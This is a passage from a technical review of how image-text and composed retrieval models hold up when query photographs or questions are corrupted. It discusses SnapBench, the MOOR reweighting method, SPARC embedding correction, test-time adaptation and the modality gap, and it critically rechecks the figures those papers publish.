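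How much the text helps also depends on the change it requests. For a separate test set called CIRR-D, Sun and colleagues sorted clean queries by the type of change. CLIP's text-only query finds the target in its top five for 43.0% of changes in number and 45.9% of changes in colour, shape or size, but for only 11.6% of requests to remove an object or change the background. A request such as "remove the lamp" names something the target should not contain. SPRC drops from about 80% on the first two types to 49.0% for removals and 58.1% for backgrounds. Text that doesn't describe the target is unlikely to help much when the reference picture is blurred, and in SnapBench a vague question even lowers accuracy.

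### Errors in the text

The reference picture can also make a search less sensitive to errors in the text. On CIRR-C, when the text has character errors such as swapped letters, CLIP searching with text alone keeps 82% of its recall, while CLIP4CIR, which also uses the picture, keeps 92%. Word-level errors, such as repeated words and homophones, reduce CLIP4CIR's recall by only 1%.

The text results on FashionIQ-C look doubtful. Removing a single space doesn't lower CLIP4CIR's recall on CIRR-C but reduces it by 29% on FashionIQ-C, where common misspellings and repeated words reduce it by 30% and 31%. The other four models in the preprint show the same pattern, and each loses nearly the same share of its recall under all three of these mild errors. This suggests that the clean and corrupted runs differ in something besides the errors. For example, FashionIQ gives two captions for each query,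 and the two runs may have combined them differently.

Rewording a request may affect results more than typing errors do. In *PinPoint*, Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that the performance of the best composed retrieval models varies by 25.1% across paraphrases of the same request.

Some recent work on "robust" composed retrieval deals with mismatched training data rather than image corruption. *INTENT* (2026) and *CREDIT* (2026) propose methods for learning from examples in which the reference picture, the text and the target don't belong together. *CREDIT* simulates this by corrupting one of the three in a random share of the training examples. *INTENT* also considers irrelevant content in the reference picture, such as a cluttered background. A model that copes with mismatched training data may or may not cope with a blurred reference picture.

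## Phone photographs and sixteen retrieval models in SnapBench

In composed retrieval, the text can partly make up for a damaged picture because it often describes the target. Questions about phone photographs usually contain much less information about the target. If someone photographs a fish at a market and asks "What kind of fish is this?", only the picture shows the species. SnapBench, which Chen and colleagues at Tencent and three universities published in August 2026, tests retrieval for such questions. It has 1,145 queries, each a photograph with a short question, and a gallery of 9,085 captioned pictures. A program corrupts only the queries, using 15 image operators at three severities and eight text operators. The results for corrupted photographs are fairly reliable, but the claim about corrupting the photograph and question together probably rests on mismatched clean scores.

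### Making the questions and labels

Chen and colleagues chose photographs with one clearly identifiable subject from a private pool of web pictures. They sampled six subject areas, such as products, food and landmarks, in the proportions found in a working search service. Google's Gemini-3-Flash named the broad category of each subject and wrote a question that contained the category but no brand, person or place name. Rule-based checks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then looked for faults. Of the 1,150 candidates, 1,145 were kept, 25 of them after repair.

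The gallery comes from the same pool, which holds nearly 100 million pictures after removal of the query photographs. A private captioning model wrote a caption for each picture that names its main subject. The labels then took three steps:

1. Two private search systems, one based on pictures and one on captions, picked 30 candidates for each query, about 34,000 pairs in total.
2. Ten annotators scored the pairs from 0 to 3 on visual similarity, relevance of the picture, accuracy of the caption and how well the text answers the question.
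3. A rule combined the four scores into one fitness score. Items with a fitness of 2 or 3 count as correct, items with 1 are hard negatives, and items with 0 stay out of the gallery.

On average, a query has 4.77 correct items and 3.50 hard negatives. All queries search the same gallery, so the remaining items were chosen for other queries.

The published version of the combining rule contradicts itself. It lists cases and applies the first that fits. One case gives a fitness of 1 to any item whose text answers the question poorly, and it comes before the case that gives 2 to a well-matched picture with such a text. Read literally, the second case never applies, so pictures of the right subject with vague captions would count as wrong. The accompanying explanation suggests that Chen and colleagues intended the opposite.

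### The models on corrupted photographs

For four of the sixteen models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and BLIP, the search averages a picture score and a text score. BLIP is used only for its embeddings, without its matching head. The other twelve are VLM-based embedding models. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which comes in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters (2B and 8B). The model reads an instruction, the picture, the text and an end marker in a single pass, and its internal state at the marker serves as the embedding. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed low-resolution pictures from the pool that supplied part of its training data, so that part gave it little practice with bad photographs.

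Averaged over all sixteen models, R@1 falls from 63.2 on clean queries to 57.9 on queries with corrupted photographs, a relative drop of 8.4%. The loss is 0.8 points at severity 1, 3.8 at severity 2 and 11.2 at severity 3. The table shows R@1 for photograph and question together, with the four families of image corruption weighted equally.

| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Relative drop, all severities |
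|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.5 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 36.1 | 12.6% |
| SigLIP | 67.0 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 51.0 | 10.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 20.7 | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 64.1 | 61.3 | 53.1 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 55.8 | 7.0% |
| GME-2B | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 55.7 | 3.0% |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 59.0 | 6.5% |
| Ops-MM-2B | 77.6 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 6.6% |
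| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 6.6% |

Ops-MM, a pair of models from Alibaba Cloud, scores highest at every severity. GME-2B loses the smallest share of its score, but it starts 17 points below Ops-MM-7B and still trails it by 12 points at severity 3. With 1,145 queries, the sampling error of each score is about 1.4 points, so gaps of one or two points between models mean little. *Fix Before Search* also reports that GME and other embedding models usually lose recall when the query picture is imperfect.

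SigLIP2's result is suspicious. It was one of the two most robust models in Maiti and Chowdhury's fashion test, but here it is the worst of the sixteen, even on clean photographs without a question, where it scores 49.3% and SigLIP scores 82.6%. Chen and colleagues mention that SigLIP2 needs a particular text setting to avoid degenerate embeddings, so the set-up may have been faulty. That setting alone wouldn't explain the low score on photographs without a question.

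At severity 3, operators that remove content, by cropping or strong downscaling, lower scores by an average of 16.3 points. Degradations such as blur, compression and bad lighting lower them by 12.5 points, overlays such as watermarks and scribbles by 10.9, and geometric changes by 5.2. A second table gives different scores for the four dual encoders under the same conditions. For example, SigLIP scores 56.1 under severe removal there and 41.7 in the main table. With the second table's scores, the average drop would be 14.0 points for removal and 6.5 for geometric changes, and the order of the families would stay the same.

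A higher severity level can be easier for a model. Ops-MM-7B scores 70.1 under geometric changes at severity 2 and 74.8 at severity 3. Rotation turns the photograph by 10, 45 and 180 degrees at severities 1, 2 and 3. An upside-down photograph keeps its edges horizontal and vertical, which may make it easier for the model than one tilted by 45 degrees.

### Corruptions with sudden collapses

Seven of the fifteen operators do little harm at lower severities but a great deal at severity 3, which Chen and colleagues call cliff behaviour.

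| Operator | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, part kept | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| Downscaling, scale | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Low resolution, scale | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Low light, brightness | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mosaic | 1 block, 20% | 2 blocks, 35% | 4 blocks, 55% |
| Watermark | single | half tiled | fully tiled |
| Defocus blur, strength | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |

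The steep fall is partly due to these settings. For instance, the strength of the defocus blur rises by 2.5 between the first two levels and by 6.5 between the last two. With a finer scale, some of the sudden drops might become gradual.

Retrieval may also collapse at severity 3 because the photograph no longer shows the target. Chen and colleagues checked this by having people judge whether the target was still identifiable in 750 photographs at severity 3, about 50 per operator. It was identifiable in only 10% of the photographs altered by mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling or cropping, but in 95% of those altered by compression, motion blur or rotation. A better model could therefore seldom help with the first group, while failed searches in the second group are due to the model.

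The SnapBench paper also attributes 89% of the severity-3 loss to the five operators in the first group. This figure doesn't fit the main results. Low light is the only one of the five in the degradation family, which accounts for 45% of the total loss. Even if low light reduced R@1 to zero and scribbles and interface overlays did no harm, the five operators would account for only 84% of the loss. They probably cause most of it, but the exact share is uncertain.

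Severity 3 contributes 71% of the average 5.3-point loss, so much of that loss comes from photographs in which people couldn't identify the target either. The 3.8-point loss at severity 2 is a better estimate of what more robust models could recover.

Chen and colleagues also inspected about 1,000 failed searches by CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. Under mild corruption, the models mostly returned a similar item of the right category. For example, a compressed photograph of a medicine box led to another box of the same brand. Mao and colleagues measured a similar pattern in CLIP, whose embeddings often kept the category after the exact match was lost. Under overlays, the models sometimes matched the background instead of the item. When a mosaic covered a car key, the search returned a different item with a similar background.

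### Coarse-text drag

Corrupting the question barely affects the joint search. Mean R@1 is 63.2 with clean questions, 63.5 with character errors, 63.7 with word errors and 63.9 with sentence-level errors. When the query is the question alone, sentence-level errors reduce mean R@1 from 20.5 to 8.3. The joint search is stable because even clean questions add little useful information to it.

Adding a text question to a photograph can even make retrieval worse, which Chen and colleagues call coarse-text drag. As an invented example, suppose someone photographs cherry blossom and asks "What flower is this?". The photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to the correct picture and 0.74 to a picture of a magnolia. The question has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption "Cherry blossom along a river" and 0.40 to "A white magnolia flower", which contains the word "flower". Averaging the two scores gives 0.55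 for the cherry blossom and 0.57 for the magnolia, so adding the question puts the magnolia first.

On clean queries, the joint search scores on average 11.2 points lower than a search that compares only the photographs with the gallery pictures. The average gap calculated from the clean scores in the paper's detailed tables is 11.0 points, and the joint search scores lower for all sixteen models. The corrupted columns below again average the four families and three severities.

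| Model | Photo and question, clean | Photo only, clean | Photo and question, corrupted photo | Photo only, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.5 | 73.5 | 43.2 | 63.1 |
| SigLIP | 67.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 83.8 | 60.9 | 77.6 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 76.3 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 72.1 |

Ops-MM-7B is far ahead of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B when the search uses both the photograph and the question, but Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scores higher with photographs alone. Its 77.6 with corrupted photographs alone is also higher than Ops-MM-7B's scores on corrupted photographs, with or without the question. Ops-MM-7B is the only model in the table that the question helps when the photograph is corrupted, by about 2 points.

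The comparison is weaker for the VLM-based models because the photo-only search also drops the captions from the gallery. Chen and colleagues ran another mode that removes only the question and keeps the captions. Measured against this mode, adding the question lowers R@1 by 20.8 points for CLIP and 11.2 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, but raises it by 2.7 for GME-7B and 29.3 for Ops-MM-7B. Three models have the same score with the photo alone, the question alone, and both together, which looks like a copying error. Across the other thirteen, the question raises R@1 by 1.8 points on average. This mode isn't a clean test either, since Ops-MM-7B seems to match a bare photograph poorly with any item that has a caption. The harm from adding the question is clearest in the dual encoders, where only the similarity between question and caption is added to the photo score.

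To test whether vague wording causes the drag, Chen and colleagues replaced each question with the name of the entity, such as "A tulip.", and repeated the search with GME-7B. The drag shrank from 7.68 points to 0.17, so vague wording explains nearly all of it, at least for this model. The joint search still only matched the photo-only search, though it should have done better, since the query now contained the answer and many of the captions name it. GME-7B apparently makes poor use of even good text.

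A second test is less convincing. It uses 69 queries whose text mentions a distinguishing detail, such as a colour or material, and the drag is smaller on them for 14 of the 16 models. The mean improvement is only 1.28 points, although the five models listed individually improve by 3.6 to 14.2, so the two exceptions must have worsened by more than 30 points combined. With so few queries, each one is worth 1.4 points. The selection also favoured queries on which a photo-only search had failed, which by itself makes the joint search look better.

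Text that adds real conditions does help. In *TRIAD* (2026), where the text states a condition or continues a dialogue, removing either the picture or the text lowered the score in all 44 combinations tested. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) may explain why models give vague text too much weight. It used the same slide documents as text, as images and as both, and text queries were on average more similar to the relevant documents in text form than in either other form. A caption may have a similar advantage over a picture when the query includes a question, although the study didn't test queries with photographs.

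### MOOR, a method that reweights the scores

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call MOOR (Modality-anchored, Outlier-aware, Optimal Reweighting). It works on the embeddings of an unchanged model and sets the weights separately for each query:

1. Standardise the embeddings. From each number in an embedding, subtract its average over the gallery and divide by its standard deviation, then scale the embedding back to length 1. This reduces the number of gallery items that turn up near almost every query.
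2. Compute four lists of scores over the gallery: photograph to picture, question to caption, photograph to caption, and question to picture.
3. Compute the correlation r between the photograph-to-picture list and each of the other three. Give each of these a gate value g = r²(1 − r)², or zero if r is negative.
4. Weight the photograph-to-picture list by its variance, and each of the others by its variance times its gate value. A list with nearly equal scores for all items then counts for little.
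5. Add up the weighted lists, divide by the sum of the weights and rank the gallery by the result.

The gate g peaks at 0.0625 when r = 0.5. It falls to 0.026 at r = 0.8, where the list mostly repeats the photograph's ranking, and to zero at r = 0, where the two have nothing in common. If all four lists had the same variance, the three that involve text would make up at most 0.1875 / 1.1875, or 16%, of the total weight. In the experiments, their share averages 6.5% on clean queries and reaches at most 7.2% under severe corruption.

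MOOR is therefore close to a photo-only search, and its gains depend on the comparison. The table shows them for clean queries.

| Model | R@1 with MOOR | Gain over photo and question | Gain over photo only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | +26.7 | +2.7 |
| SigLIP | 83.6 | +16.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 85.1 | +19.6 | +1.3 |
| GME-7B | 77.6 | +9.6 | +1.3 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 80.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 |

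Over all models and conditions, MOOR's mean R@1 is 69.8. A baseline labelled as photo-only search with standardised embeddings, which ignores the question, does nearly as well at 69.4.

MOOR should help most when the photograph is badly degraded and retrieval has to rely on the question, but it barely raises the text's weight in those cases. Under severe content removal, it lowers Ops-MM-7B's R@1 by 7.4 points, from 71.0 to 63.6. Choosing the best weight for each query would give a mean of 80.1, which suggests room for a better method, but no real system could reach that figure because the choice requires knowing the correct answers.

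### Corrupting the photograph and the question together

Chen and colleagues tested six pairs of image and text corruption, for example JPEG compression with an inserted letter, or low light with swapped words. To see whether the losses add up, they compute

extra loss = joint loss − (loss from the photograph alone + loss from the question alone)

The two separate losses add up to 6.0 points on average, but the reported joint loss is 13.6 points, 7.6 more than their sum. The paper concludes that separate tests can't predict how a model performs when both parts of a query are damaged.

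The two GME models account for much of this figure. Each has an extra loss of more than 36 points, and without them the mean is 3.5. Their results look like a technical problem. Even at severity 1, GME-7B loses 48 points more from compression with an inserted letter than from the two faults separately. In five of the six pairs, its R@1 is between 17 and 23, about the level it reaches with the question alone. Chen and colleagues found that GME puts 98% of its attention on the photograph whatever the text, so a typing error should hardly affect it. The most likely explanation is that the photographs didn't reach the model in those five runs.

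For the other fourteen models, the clean scores in the paper's breakdown of the joint results by severity differ from those in the main results. For most models, the difference is almost equal to the reported extra loss.

| Model | Clean R@1, main results | Clean R@1, joint breakdown | Difference | Reported extra loss | Extra loss minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 69.8 | 1.8 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
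| GME-2B | 61.8 | 60.4 | −1.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| CLIP | 49.5 | 63.8 | 14.3 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 77.8 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −1.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 39.8 | 49.7 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| UME-R1-7B | 60.2 | 71.0 | 10.8 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| BLIP | 57.3 | 64.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| SigLIP | 67.0 | 68.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| E5-V | 59.1 | 59.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
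| Jina-V4 | 65.8 | 66.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| RzenEmbed-7B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Ops-MM-2B | 77.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 62.5 | 50.4 | −12.1 | −11.7 | 0.4 |
| VLM2Vec-Full | 57.6 | 43.1 | −14.5 | −15.8 | −1.3 |

One would expect this pattern if Chen and colleagues had subtracted the joint scores from one set of clean scores and the single-corruption scores from the other. That would also explain the otherwise implausible result that corrupting both photograph and question raises VLM2Vec-Full's R@1 9.6 points above its clean score. Adding 9.6 to the lower clean score of 43.1 gives 52.7, which is 4.9 points below the main clean score of 57.6 and close to the 6.2-point loss predicted from the separate tests.

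With the difference subtracted, the mean extra loss of the fourteen models is 0.4 points, and only CLIP's is larger than 3.5. For most models, the combined loss is then about the sum of the separate losses. This is an inference from the published tables, and rerunning the joint tests with one set of clean scores would show whether it is correct.

Pairing clean and corrupted runs is supposed to prevent this kind of error. ImageNet-C also pairs them, and *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit that alters texts to make language models fail, compares each altered text with the original. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present pairing as SnapBench's advantage over both. Unlike either, SnapBench tests damaged pictures and texts in the same query.

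### The private pool, the preselected gallery and the synthetic corruptions

The released benchmark includes the queries and the gallery, so anyone can test a new model on them. Outsiders cannot rebuild the gallery or enlarge it in the same way, because the picture pool, the captioning model and the two search systems that chose the candidates are private.

The choice of those search systems may have influenced the results. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *ECCV Caption* when they looked for missing correct pairs in COCO. Five models each proposed their top five matches, and people judged the proposals. The resulting labels favoured different models depending on which model had made the proposals, which could change the ranking of the tested models. Using several different models reduced the bias. SnapBench relies on two search systems, and one can't tell which of the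 sixteen models they resemble without knowing what they are.

Preselection also makes the gallery easier. It left out the roughly 72% of candidates that had a fitness of 0, although a search system had ranked each of them among the 30 best matches for its query. Searching with the questions alone gives an R@1 of 20.5, which would be impossible among 100 million pictures, where "What kind of fish is this?" fits far too many items. When *VecDBLens* (2026) expanded the galleries of Flickr30K and COCO from their test sets to a much larger pool, Qwen3-VL embeddings kept 72.3% of their R@10, CLIP 49.6% and SigLIP2 33.2%. A model's lead in a gallery of 9,085 may grow or shrink in a real collection.

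The more serious problem for measuring robustness is that the search systems used the clean photographs to choose the candidates. The gallery therefore contains the close neighbours of each clean photograph but not those of its corrupted versions. A dark, blurred picture of a fish might resemble hundreds of other dark pictures in the pool that a search with the clean photograph would not find, so the measured losses are probably too small.

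Missing labels can affect the losses, although Chen and colleagues argue that they can't because an unlabelled correct item lowers the clean and corrupted scores equally. If an unlabelled correct item ranks first for the clean photograph and a labelled one ranks first after mild blur, the clean search counts as a failure and the blurred one as a success, so blur appears to help. Chen and colleagues checked 100 queries against 2,000 unlabelled pairs and estimated an effect of at most 0.22 points on R@1, so the error is probably small in a gallery of this size.

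Programs generate the corruptions, and Chen and colleagues made two comparisons with real use. Automatic checks of 5,000 uploads to Tencent's search service found that 70.6% had a fault in the photograph or the question, and 34.7% had faults in both. The checks on photographs measured blur, darkness, overexposure and compression. The paper also reports how often real photographs have missing content, overlays and geometric distortion. The four measurements can't detect these faults, and the paper doesn't explain how they were found.

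The second comparison used 200 other uploads. The models' robustness ranking was similar to their ranking on synthetic corruptions (rank correlation 0.83), and degradation and removal were again the most harmful families. For the 47 uploads with faults in both photograph and question, the extra loss was 6.2 points, which may have the same problems as the main figure. It is also unclear how a loss could be measured here, since a real user's blurred photograph has no sharp version to compare it with. Photographing the same objects twice, once carefully and once in a hurry, would supply such pairs, much as Ramos and colleagues did with two cameras.

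## Methods that make retrieval less sensitive to corruption

MOOR mostly changes how much each score counts and gains little over a photo-only search. SPARC, by Mao and colleagues, takes a more direct approach and corrects the embedding of the damaged picture before comparing it with the gallery. They tested it on the 85 image settings of Flickr30K-IP and COCO-IP. Other methods adapt the model to incoming queries, move the gallery's embeddings or have a multimodal language model check the results. Some systems repair the picture before the search. RobustVisRAG targets degraded document pages.

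### How SPARC corrects a query

Mao and colleagues found that the embedding of a damaged query often still contains enough information to identify the broad category when the search no longer finds the right match. They call this latent multimodal knowledge, meaning information in the output of CLIP's encoders that the cosine ranking doesn't use well. When they masked 75% of an object's surroundings but left the object visible, simple classifiers on the encoder's local features kept 95.7% to 97.2% of their original precision at naming the category.

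A search with SPARC takes five steps:

1. CLIP's unchanged encoder turns the damaged picture into an embedding z of length 1.
2. A small two-layer network h reads z and proposes a change, h(z). SPARC keeps only the part of the change at right angles to z, which is r = h(z) − (h(z) · z) z.
3. It adds r to z and scales the result back to length 1, which gives the corrected embedding g.
4. It mixes the two embeddings as 0.4z + 0.6g and scales the mixture to length 1.
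5. It ranks the gallery by cosine similarity to the mixture.

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the corrupted image has the embedding z = (0.6, 0.8). The correct caption is at (0.96, 0.28) and a wrong one is at (0.28, 0.96). They score 0.80 and 0.94, so the wrong caption ranks first. If the network outputs (0.5, 0), the part perpendicular to z is r = (0.32, −0.24). The corrected embedding is then about (0.85, 0.52), and the mixture is about (0.77, 0.64). With the mixture, the correct caption scores 0.92 and the wrong one 0.83, so the correct caption ranks first.

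Text queries have their own correction network, and the two networks work independently during a search.

### What SPARC learns and what stays frozen

Training changes only the two small networks. CLIP's encoders stay frozen, so the gallery embeddings stay the same too. Mao and colleagues trained on pictures with a grey rectangle over the central half of their area and on captions with 25%, 50% or 75% of the words deleted. The undamaged versions served as a reference. The training objective rewards several things:

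- A corrected picture should match its own corrected caption better than the other captions in the batch, as in CLIP's original training.
- Corrected embeddings should lie close to the embeddings of the undamaged picture and caption. An extra penalty applies until the distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, has shrunk to 75% of its initial value. If the damaged picture has a similarity of 0.80 to the clean one, this penalty ends at 0.85.
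- A corrected picture-caption pair should have the same neighbours as the undamaged pair.
- An undamaged query should pass through almost unchanged.
- The correction should not reduce the margin of a query that already ranks a correct item first.

For the last goal, let m₀ be the margin before the correction and m₁ the margin after it. The penalty is (m₀ − m₁) / 0.07 if m₀ is positive and the margin has shrunk, and zero otherwise. For example, a fall from +0.02 to −0.01 gives a penalty of 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43. Queries that were already failing get no penalty because they have no correct result to preserve.

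The mixing step and the margin penalty only partly protect the searches that CLIP had got right. Without them, the correction spoiled 7.0% of these searches on Flickr30K and 8.0% on COCO. With both, it still spoiled 5.0% and 5.5%. These figures are averages over masked pictures and shortened captions.

Much of SPARC's design adds little to retrieval accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that keeps the network, the mixing step and the margin penalty but learns only to reproduce the undamaged embeddings. Averaged over the masking and word-deletion tests on Flickr30K, R@1 was 33.2 for unmodified CLIP, 44.7 for the simpler version and 45.2 for SPARC. On COCO, the scores were 14.9, 25.1 and 25.6.

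Two other experiments support the idea that the correction relies on details that survive the corruption. SPARC's gains were more than six times larger when the query still contained the detail that distinguished the right match. Removing the part of the correction that pointed along category-related directions also undid many more of the rescued searches than removing a random part of the same size. SPARC would probably do little for a photograph if blur had completely erased the frisbee.

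### SPARC on corrupted pictures

The table shows R@1 for finding captions using a picture as the query. The corrupted scores are averages over all 85 image settings. All methods start from CLIP ViT-B/32. RVSE trains on pictures and texts altered in ways that preserve their meaning. Random erasing trains on pictures with random rectangles removed.

| Method | Flickr30K clean | Flickr30K corrupted | Relative drop | COCO clean | COCO corrupted | Relative drop |
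|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 79.3 | 57.8 | 27.1% | 50.1 | 33.3 | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 78.0 | 59.6 | 23.6% | 51.3 | 35.4 | 31.0% |
| Random erasing | 79.4 | 60.8 | 23.4% | 51.3 | 35.2 | 31.4% |
| TCR | 79.1 | 63.1 | 20.2% | 49.6 | 39.9 | 19.5% |
| RVSE | 78.8 | 68.0 | 13.7% | 51.7 | 42.2 | 18.5% |
| SPARC | 80.4 | 68.1 | 15.3% | 54.6 | 45.1 | 17.3% |

SPARC has the highest score under corruption on both collections, but its lead over RVSE on Flickr30K is only 0.11 points, about the difference between repeated training runs of SPARC. The two are therefore tied there, and RVSE has the smaller relative drop. SPARC's 3-point lead on COCO is more convincing. SPARC is also much better when the central half of each Flickr30K picture is covered, with an R@1 of 52.5, compared with 36.7 for unmodified CLIP and 30.3 for RVSE.

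SPARC's training pictures were corrupted only with grey rectangles, not with noise, blur or fog. Fine-tuned CLIP was trained on the same kind of masked pictures and scores 52.4 on the half-covered ones, almost equal to SPARC. On the 85 corruption settings, however, it gains only 2 points over unmodified CLIP, while SPARC gains 10 on Flickr30K and 12 on COCO. Full fine-tuning may teach the encoder to handle grey rectangles in particular. SPARC's network receives only the finished embedding, so it may have to learn a more general correction. Mao and colleagues didn't isolate this effect.

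Some of SPARC's gain is unrelated to corruption. It also raises R@1 on clean COCO images by 4.5 points, probably because it learns from COCO's own captions.

Using a better encoder may help as much as SPARC. The zero-shot CLIP that Qiu and colleagues tested on these corruptions ranked a correct caption first for 75.3% of the Flickr30K pictures and 45.9% of the COCO pictures, more than SPARC achieves here. Its scores on clean data were also higher, which suggests that they used a larger version of CLIP. SPARC can also be combined with a better encoder. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, it raised average R@1 on masked pictures and shortened captions from 42.2 to 57.2 on Flickr30K and from 18.1 to 34.6 on COCO.

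All these tests corrupt only the query, so they don't show whether SPARC would help someone search an archive of blurred photographs by text. Mao and colleagues list corruption of both the query and the searched collection as future work.

SPARC adds little computation at search time. Its two networks have 1.05 million parameters for CLIP ViT-B/32, or 0.69% of the 151 million that full fine-tuning updates, and each query passes through only one of them. The stored gallery embeddings remain valid, whereas fine-tuning the encoders means encoding the whole gallery again. The bigger drawback is the need for training data. Mao and colleagues trained separate networks for each encoder and collection, using 29,000 captioned pictures for Flickr30K and 113,287 for COCO. A shop or archive without such pairs would have to collect them or use networks trained on other data, which may not transfer.

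### Adapting to unlabelled queries

Test-time adaptation adjusts a system while it is in use, guided only by the queries that arrive, so it needs no labelled examples. *Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* applies this approach to retrieval with a method named TCR. Query shift means that the queries differ from the model's training data, for instance because they are blurred.

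Mao and colleagues describe how TCR spreads the query embeddings more evenly through the embedding space, which counters the bunching that corruption causes. TCR also reduces the distance between the queries as a group and the gallery. Neither change requires knowing which gallery item is correct for a query.

In the comparison above, TCR beats unmodified CLIP by 5.3 points on corrupted Flickr30K pictures and by 6.6 on corrupted COCO. On clean pictures, the adaptation lowers the score by only 0.2 points on Flickr30K and 0.5 on COCO. These results may not reflect test-time adaptation alone, because Mao and colleagues gave the trainable baselines in their comparison masked training pictures from the same collections.

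The lack of labels also creates risks, though the examples here are hypothetical and have not been tested. Suppose visitors to a ski resort submit 500 photographs of snowy slopes. Their embeddings lie close together because the photographs are alike, not because they are corrupted. An objective that spreads queries apart could then exaggerate accidental differences, such as the colour of a jacket. Reducing the distance between the queries and the gallery has a similar weakness. If the queries all show skiing and the gallery covers every subject, their average embeddings should differ, and pulling them together could remove some of what makes a skiing picture recognisable.

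A method that learns from its own search results can reinforce its mistakes. If blur makes the model return a caption about a ball for a photograph of a frisbee, treating that caption as correct makes the model more likely to repeat the error. If the updates carry over from one query to the next, they could also cause errors in later searches.

The Flickr30K and COCO tests are favourable to adaptation because their photographs cover many subjects and each test run applies one corruption at one severity to all of them. A phone search service receives dark, cropped and sharp photographs mixed together, so an adjustment that suits one query may not suit the next. A harder test would use a mixed stream of queries, some from a narrow subject area, and measure whether recall on clean queries falls over time.

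### Closing the gap between picture and text embeddings

TCR tries to reduce the modality gap between image and text embeddings. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) argue that closing this gap makes retrieval more stable, and they offer a proof. Their result concerns a different kind of damage than image blur.

Chowers and colleagues first explain why a gap exists between pictures and captions in the embedding space, even though training rewards a picture for being close to its caption. The picture only has to be closer to its own caption than to all the others, which is possible even if all pictures lie on one side of the space and all captions on the other. Untrained models start with pictures and texts in two tight, separate clusters. In their account, early training flattens each cluster along the line between them, so that all pictures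 have one value in that direction and all captions another. If each item also receives the same total matching weight, which was roughly true late in their simulations, the pull towards the right match and the push from the wrong ones cancel out along that line. Training then improves the alignment in all other directions and leaves the gap in place.

The robustness proof uses a picture query y and two captions, x₁ (the current first result) and x₂. With y measured from the midpoint between the captions, the margin is (x₁ − x₂) · y. Random noise with variance σ² in each number of the caption embeddings adds a random term to the margin, whose variance is

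2σ²‖y‖²

The longer y is, the more the noise can disturb the order. Moving the query towards the captions along the gap shortens y, so the noise has less effect. The margin stays the same because the gap is at right angles to the difference between the captions.

For example, if the margin is 0.02, as for the clean frisbee photograph, and σ is 0.01, the noise reverses the order in about 12% of cases when y has length 1.2. If closing the gap shortens y to 0.8, the noise reverses the order in about 4% of cases.

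In practice, the gap isn't exactly at right angles to the differences between gallery items. Chowers and colleagues therefore find the directions in which the gallery varies, remove those components from the gap vector and move the whole gallery by what remains. This needs no training. They call a search robust if its first result stays the same when noise is added, whether or not that result is correct.

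Most of the experiments test classifying pictures by comparing them with class names, or answering multiple-choice questions about pictures. Closing the gap made the answers more stable under noise without changing clean accuracy. There is less evidence on retrieval. One test with SigLIP, on finding captions for COCO pictures, used a relaxed version of the method that closes more of the gap but can change the ranking. The reported drop in R@1 was negligible compared with the gain in stability. The method also improved stability when the stored embeddings were rounded to save space, which is a realistic source of this kind of noise.

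Chowers and colleagues add noise to embeddings rather than pixels, and in their proof the noise affects the captions, x₁ and x₂. Blurring a query photograph changes only y. They also prove that if all captions move by the same vector, at right angles to the directions in which they differ, the nearest caption to any query stays the same. So if blur made the search return the ball caption, it will still return that caption after the gap has closed. Under the paper's assumptions, then, closing the gap can't help with corrupted picture queries. Where TCR improves such searches, the improvement must come from something other than this kind of shift, such as spreading the queries or moving them in directions in which the captions differ.

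The argument is more relevant when the query is text and the gallery holds corrupted images, because the damage is then in the gallery embeddings. But the proof still assumes noise that averages to zero and affects each direction independently, whereas fog over every image in a gallery probably shifts all their embeddings in a similar direction. Chowers and colleagues had the same problem with reworded texts, whose embeddings changed in a strongly correlated way. Accuracy on reworded answers still rose when they closed the gap, so the method can work outside its assumptions. Running it on the image galleries of COCO-IP would be a simple next test.

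### A multimodal language model as judge

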